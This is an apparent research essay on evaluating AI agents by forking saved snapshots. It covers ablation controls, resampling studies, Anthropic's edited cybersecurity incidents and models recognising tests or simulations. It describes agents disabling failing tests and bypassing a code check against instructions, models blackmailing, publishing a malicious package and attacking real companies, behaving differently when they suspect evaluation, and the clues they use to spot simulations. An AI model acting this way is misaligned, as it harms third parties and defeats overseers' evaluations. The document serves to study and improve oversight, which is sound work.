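Once an evaluator has found a dangerous snapshot, more forks can help show which part of it raises the risk. Suppose forks of the billing agent from step 140 disable a test 40% of the time. The evaluator suspects a line in the agent's notes, "Flaky tests keep blocking the release", and runs four groups of forks:

- **Unedited forks**, restored in the same way as the others. Without them, the evaluator might blame the note for an effect of the copying process.
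- **Forks without the note**, and with everything else unchanged.
- **Forks with a harmless note of the same length** in its place, since any change to the text might affect the model.
- **A fresh agent** with the same files and the same failing tests but no history.

If the fresh agent also disables a test 40% of the time, the task is the cause, and the evaluator can stop looking through the history. If the fresh agent does so 2% of the time and removing the note lowers the forks' rate to 5%, the note explains most of the difference.

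The evaluator should now run many forks from one snapshot, because the question is about this particular state. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 20%, the evaluator needs about 80 forks in each group. With 20 in each, the expected result is eight failures in one group and four in the other, a difference that often occurs by chance. The result applies only to this state, so the evaluator should repeat the test on snapshots from other jobs before concluding that such notes are dangerous in general.

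Removing one part of the agent's state at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If a note complains about flaky tests and the compaction summary repeats the complaint, forks may still disable tests 40% of the time when the evaluator removes only one of them, and stop only when both are removed. The evaluator should therefore also remove suspected causes together, and try adding each one to a fresh agent.

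The model may also restore what the evaluator removed. When Macar and colleagues deleted a sentence from a model's reasoning about blackmail, the model often expressed the same idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. Before this correction, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. Afterwards, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail. An agent has even more ways to recover lost information. The billing agent, for example, could read its test logs and write the same note again.

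Sometimes no single step is the cause. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and selected 40 cases where it gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. Hundreds of slightly biased steps in an agent's history could likewise add up to a dangerous state. Removing any one of them would change little, but forks from successive points would show the risk rising.

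### From what caused it to what the model meant

Editing a note can show that a behavior depends on it, but not whether the model knew it was doing something wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such cases, calls a bad action misalignment if the model knew that it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm. The essay lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have less alarming explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when its prompt told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, and in 18% without that instruction.

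The essay also describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to make a small change to a code library. An automatic check blocked the change until the model fixed a large number of older errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. As the investigators reduced the number of errors, the model bypassed the check steadily less often, which fits the explanation that it was avoiding work. When they described the situation to the model as someone else's, it never recommended leaving the errors unfixed, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task.

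To test whether the model would hide its workarounds, the investigators let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its changes. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after a workaround than after honest work. They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but noted that it might have recognized the test.

Varying the number of errors gives stronger evidence than removing them all, because few other explanations predict a steady decline. An evaluator could likewise vary the number of failed attempts in the billing agent's history. *Model Incrimination* offers six agent environments for practicing such investigations.

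### Edits that create impossible states

Editing a snapshot may produce a state that no agent would reach in deployment. If the evaluator deletes the note about flaky tests but the summary still contains "see my notes on flaky tests", the fork may spend its next steps looking for the missing note, or conclude that someone has tampered with its memory. Forks from this state still misbehave at some rate, but because the state never occurs in deployment, that rate is weak evidence of the note's effect there.

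The simplest precaution is to search the whole snapshot for references to the deleted item and edit them consistently. A better one is to use only states that the agent reached by itself. The evaluator can go back to just before the agent wrote the note, start many forks, and compare those that write it with those that don't. However, the forks that don't write the note may also have investigated the failing tests more carefully, which could be why they behave better. To test the note's effect separately, the evaluator can copy a note from one fork into another that didn't write one, and check that nothing else in the second fork's history contradicts it.

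Macar and colleagues used a similar method for single sentences. They had the model generate many candidates at the point of the edit and kept those with the meaning they wanted. In the blackmail scenario, these sentences had no visible effect on the text around them in 11% of cases, compared with 25% to 28% for sentences from other sources. An unnatural edit can therefore fail to affect the model's output and make a real cause look unimportant.

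### What Anthropic found when it edited its incidents

The most detailed published use of these methods on real incidents is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), which reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. These incidents are separate from the one at the UK AI Security Institute. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic wrote that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

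That explanation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. For the September assessment, Anthropic returned to all three incidents, edited the transcripts at chosen points and had the same models continue from there. It copied the text of each run but not the computers involved. When a continuation lasted several turns, a Claude model simulated the results of the tool calls.

| Model and situation | Edit | Result without the edit | Result with the edit |
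|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing malicious code | Signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificates | About 45% acted outside the test environment | About 45% |
| Internal research model, on recognizing a real company | A fictitious company name | 5.5% backed off within ten turns | 0% |
| The same | Reasoning that begins by stating that the target is real | 5.5% backed off | 100% |
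| The same | Reasoning that begins with a neutral statement | 5.5% backed off | 14% |
| Opus 4.7, on finding a real company's website | A record showing that the business was years old | 69% accessed or attacked it | 67% |
| The same | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 69% accessed or attacked it | 23% |
| The same | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 69% accessed or attacked it | 0% |

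In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly said in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. If it went ahead because of this belief, evidence against the belief should have made it more cautious. Adding such evidence raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but didn't significantly change what it did. In one continuation, it noted that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and proceeded "regardless".

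A clear enough statement can stop the model, but real systems rarely provide one. When a tool's output was edited to say that the host was on the public internet and was "not a range replica", the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Ordinary network software wouldn't print such a line, so the model may have taken it as a message from the people running the exercise.

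Anthropic also used a version of the fresh-agent control. It showed each tool result from the incident to a new instance of Mythos 5, without the history, and asked whether the result came from a real system. The new instances judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Asking the question may explain part of this gap, since nobody had asked the original model to judge each result.

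A second experiment avoids that problem by asking the model about real-world effects at many points in the original transcript. Soon after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. The weights were the same throughout, so the model's stated belief depended on its accumulated state, including what each summary kept. Answers also depended on the supposed audience, as the share acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note.

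In the second incident, Anthropic's internal research model, its most recent, recognized that its target was a real company and stopped the attack. Anthropic took some comfort from this in July. But when Anthropic repeatedly continued the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome was unusual, which a single run could not have shown.

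Whether the model would have stopped eventually depends on the same correlation that affects the sampling design. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten turns, 43% of runs would stop within 100 turns and about 94% within 500. If most runs had instead settled into a state where the model almost never stops, they could continue indefinitely. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is more likely. Longer forks from the same point would help answer this.

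The neutral statement in the table was a control for the effect of inserting any text into the model's reasoning. The model backed off in 14% of runs with the neutral statement, up from 5.5% without it, so the insertion itself may have had some effect. But the model backed off in 100% of runs when the inserted text explicitly stated that the target was real, so that statement almost certainly mattered.

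Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real company, so more evidence of this did not change its behavior, but telling it that access was not permitted did. The three models therefore seem to have gone ahead for different reasons, although the July account had attributed most of their behavior to one false belief. Mythos 5 continued despite signs that it might do real harm, the research model usually stopped only when it stated in its reasoning that the target was real, and Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission.

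### When a reminder comes too early

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message came right before the model's next action, 90% of continuations stopped immediately. When one, two or three of the model's turns came between the message and the next action, 55%, 45% and 40% stopped, respectively. Without the message, none did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

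The later figures come from states that would seldom occur. The edited record shows an agent that received a reminder and carried on for up to three turns, but nine in ten agents would have stopped in the first turn. The experiment is good evidence that a few turns of contrary behavior can outweigh an instruction, much as an invented history can act as a precedent, but it doesn't show that reminders fail 60% of the time after three turns. To measure that, an evaluator would insert the reminder, let the forks continue, and count how many were still attacking three turns later.

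### What changed in Anthropic's account

In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it had inferred the models' beliefs too confidently from their statements alone. It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task despite possible harm. Anthropic no longer treats a stated belief as enough to explain an action, but it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

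The resampling was limited because the edited outputs and simulated tools couldn't fully reproduce the original environments, and AI graders classified most of the results. Each continuation also began after the model had taken many steps toward the harmful action, so some of the misbehavior may have just continued a pattern. Anthropic therefore ran models through new simulated exercises from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, so the original history wasn't necessary for this kind of behavior.

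The two methods gave different results for a newer model, Opus 5. It declined to proceed every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, but almost always proceeded at the equivalent point in the research model's transcript. In the exercises that began from scratch, it took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs. The rate from scratch is the better guide to how often the model would misbehave in such exercises, though an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior. Neither method estimates a rate for deployment, since Anthropic doesn't know how often users create the conditions that produced these failures.

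Other investigators can repeat such experiments only if they can run the models. The Decoder reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigators to be able to do so, and to have complete transcripts or environments. The essay on warning shots adds that companies have to save the message history and snapshots of the file system when they monitor agents, or an incident may be impossible to reproduce. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

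## Whether an agent can tell that it has been forked

Even a fork from a perfect snapshot can mislead the evaluator if the agent notices that it is being evaluated. Suppose the billing agent disables a failing test in 20% of runs when it thinks its work is real, but in only 2% when it suspects an evaluation. If half the forks become suspicious, the evaluator will measure *p*(*s*) as 11%. The deployed agent, which has little reason to be suspicious, will disable the test nearly twice as often.

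Suspicion can also raise the estimate. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model that thinks its alignment is being tested, which may become more careful, from one that thinks its surroundings are simulated, which may become less careful because it believes its actions can't hurt anyone. For example, a billing agent that decided the payment firm was fake might send money to anybody. The evaluator therefore has to find out what a fork suspects as well as how often.

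### Recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers can ask a model whether a run is a test, search its reasoning for unprompted remarks about testing, or check whether believing it is being tested changes its actions. These methods can give very different results. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 written scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the task was for, it named alignment testing in 45%. The question may have prompted some of those guesses, and the 2% excludes any suspicion the model didn't write down.

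Actions are harder to interpret. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, reports that three open-weight models each acted unsafely less often in episodes where they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of episodes with suspicion and 39% of those without. An obviously dangerous instruction could produce both suspicion and caution, so the suspicion may not have caused the caution. Models that suspect a test also don't always behave well. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct in a simulated evaluation, then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

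Measuring the effect of a belief requires changing it and keeping everything else the same. OpenAI states in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that o3's remarks about being in an alignment test causally influenced how often it misbehaved. OpenAI uses "metagaming" more broadly to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as presented, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. The billing agent would be metagaming if it left a failing test alone only because a hidden monitor might read its commands. Such an agent could behave well in every fork but still misbehave in deployment whenever it thought nobody was watching.

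### OpenAI's comparison with real conversations

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations, in traditional tests and in a simulated deployment, where it continued conversations from its actual deployment. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. Other monitors searched the original model's reasoning.

| Source | Detector labels it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
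|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's intentions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of capability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes mainly from one large dataset, where the rate was 43.7%. In the other scheming datasets, it never exceeded about 14%.

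Monitors also rated how much metagaming affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 0.08 in real use, 0.05 in simulated deployment, 50.5 in scheming tests and 72.7 in reward-hacking tests. The monitors based these ratings on reading the model's reasoning, and nobody checked them by changing the model's beliefs.

The comparison is good evidence that real prefixes remove the most obvious signs of a test. This is unsurprising, since every simulated conversation was real up to the last response. The small remaining difference was toward less suspicion in the simulation, which had about 21 explicit mentions of an alignment test, compared with 54 in a similar number of real conversations.

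### Why long runs may be different

A model has few chances to notice something odd during a single chat response, but a fork that works for 200 steps receives 200 results from its environment. If each simulated result had an independent 1% chance of giving the test away, about 87% of forks would notice before the end.

Longer episodes don't necessarily make suspicion more common. *SayDo* found suspicion in the model's reasoning in 19% of single-turn episodes but only 6% of closed-loop ones, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Most of the episodes that showed suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

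The closest evidence on long forks comes from Järviniemi and colleagues' continuations of the AISI incident. In 9% of runs, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated. GPT-6 Astra considered this much more often, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis because they couldn't trust its results. In the 100 written scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for every other model.

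GPT-6 Astra still tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of those runs. This broke the rules of its task even in a simulation, but the model might not have tried it if it had believed the outsiders were real. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for this model. Near-parity in a test on GPT-5.2 is therefore weak reassurance about a long fork of a 2026 model.

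Deployed agents also sometimes suspect that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's real internal traffic. A faithful fork should be suspicious about as often as its original, so the evaluator needs to compare the fork's rate with the original's.

### Text the model didn't write

Continuation evaluations often put text that the model did not write into its turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice. They collected harmless preferences, such as preferring indie games to blockbusters, and kept those that a model expressed consistently across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn.

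The researchers measured detection, meaning that the model denied having written the text when asked, and resistance, meaning that it went back to its usual preference. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing unaltered text. Under the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

Detection and resistance often did not occur together. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in about 49% of trials, but in roughly half of those it still claimed the inserted text as its own. Foreign style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected resistance. An evaluator who counts only explicit denials would miss many cases where the insertion failed to influence the model.

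After continuation evaluations with planted misbehavior, Wang and colleagues also asked models whether they had written the earlier turns. Opus 4.5 disowned the planted turns in 88% of cases. This test had no control, because researchers rarely have transcripts in which the same model began serious misbehavior by itself, so some of the 88% may reflect a general tendency to disown bad behavior. On ordinary coding tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful runs as well as other models' work, and GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim a run that had succeeded. When Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected unprompted.

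A fork of the same model avoids this problem because the earlier turns are its own. Turns written by another model may matter even if the model never notices the difference, because they can change the probabilities of its next words. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open-weight models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy, meaning it was more certain of the next word, when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was nearly absent in models with about two billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

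Restoring a transcript can still introduce text that wasn't in the original. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the evaluation software added hidden tags when it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text, and removing them substantially changed its answers. Rewriting the agent's notes or summaries also introduces new text. The evaluator should compare the exact text that the model receives in the fork with what the original received.

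### Simulated coding sessions and real ones

A forked agent may have a real history but continue in a simulated environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. They took logs of their institute's work with Claude Code, had a language model summarize the task in each session, and ran those tasks again in a simulator. The simulator copied Claude Code's tools and context management, while another model played the user and generated the tool results.

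Each tested model then saw a real session and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could pick out sessions that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, even though the same simulator produced them. Their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject.

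Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between suspicion caused by the environment and suspicion caused by the task. For the models of the time, they had largely removed the clues in the environment, but not those in the task. Forks have an advantage here because the evaluator doesn't invent the task. If the billing agent's failing migration looks like a test to the fork, it will look like one to the deployed agent too, so the suspicion is part of the behavior the evaluator wants to measure. This no longer holds once the evaluator adds a temptation the original never faced.

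The result is also becoming dated, since it covers models from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's 89% came from a simulator built on the same open-source tool, Petri. The two studies asked different questions about different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a simulator that fooled Opus 4.5 may not fool its successors.

### Clues that come from copying

Forking creates some clues that neither a fresh test nor an invented transcript has. Few of them have published measurements.

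| Clue | How the billing agent might meet it | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Three days pass between two commands | One report of agents noticing a frozen clock in a simulation, but none for restored agents |
| Dead connection | The open login to the staging server fails on the first command | None |
| Missing reply | A colleague who usually answers within an hour stays silent | None |
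| Tool results | A test suite that used to take four minutes finishes at once | Models called their results fabricated in under 10% to 89% of simulated runs |
| Evaluator's question | A message asks whether the payment could harm anyone | Only a related test, with warnings about inserted text |

The agents in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) worked out that they were in a simulator partly because two readings of the clock gave the same time. The developers made each tool call move the clock forward slightly and fixed several other clues. After these changes, words for simulation appeared in the agents' written reports in only three of 672 episodes, but an agent can suspect a simulation without mentioning it in its report.

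*SCLATE* (2026), a system for testing agents over long periods, uses a clock that runs at normal speed while the agent works and can skip ahead between events. A fork could use such a clock to start at the moment of its snapshot. However, even a correct date can arouse suspicion. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the year 2026 as evidence that it was in a simulation, although that was the actual year.

Agents can also test their surroundings. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' runs, Opus 5 considered cryptographically verifying a website's security certificate. A tool simulator can write a certificate that looks real, but it can't produce a valid signature by guessing. Running the fork's commands on a real copy of its machine removes this kind of clue from local files and programs, but not from simulated outside services.

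An evaluator's question may put the idea of a test into the agent's context. Wang and colleagues found that warning models about possible insertions made them more likely to detect and resist the insertions, but also more likely to disown text that had not been altered. The evaluator can avoid this by asking in a separate fork and then discarding it.

An evaluator studying whether dead connections and missing replies reveal a fork would have to start from scratch. One workable experiment could test an agent in an environment the evaluator fully owns. Some runs would continue without interruption, and others would go through a save and restore with one clue added at a time. Comparing how often the agents became suspicious, and how often they misbehaved, would show which clues matter. No such experiment appears to have been published.

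### A real past and a simulated future

A long, genuine history should make an agent slower to suspect a test. Suppose that at step 140 the billing agent would put the odds of a test at 1 to 1,000, and that each simulated result is 5% more likely in a test than in real work. If the agent updated its odds consistently, they would become even after 142 more steps. With an invented history and starting odds of 1 to 10, they would become even after 48 steps. However, one absurd result could eliminate the delay that the genuine history provides.

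A forked agent can also compare the simulation with its history. A fresh copy doesn't know how long the test suite takes or how a particular colleague writes. The billing agent has 140 steps of examples, so a simulator may have to be more accurate for a fork than for an ordinary test.

Models don't always follow the evidence this closely. In 25 resumed runs of the AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. But in 18 runs, another model judged that the new tool results were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they supported a link in only one run. An agent's growing belief in a simulation can therefore come from its commitment to its plan, and doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator is getting worse.

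An agent may become suspicious precisely because it is considering something harmful, so discarding suspicious forks could bias the measured rate of misbehavior. Reporting a range is safer. Suppose six of 100 forks express suspicion, and ten of the other 94 misbehave. The rate is 10% if none of the six would have misbehaved without the suspicion, and 16% if all of them would have. With 89 suspicious forks and one failure among the other 11, the range is 1% to 90%, which is too wide to be useful.

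This range also depends on whether the model writes down its suspicions. In one of OpenAI's tests, metagaming in o3's reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of capability training and release, while misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about the grading.
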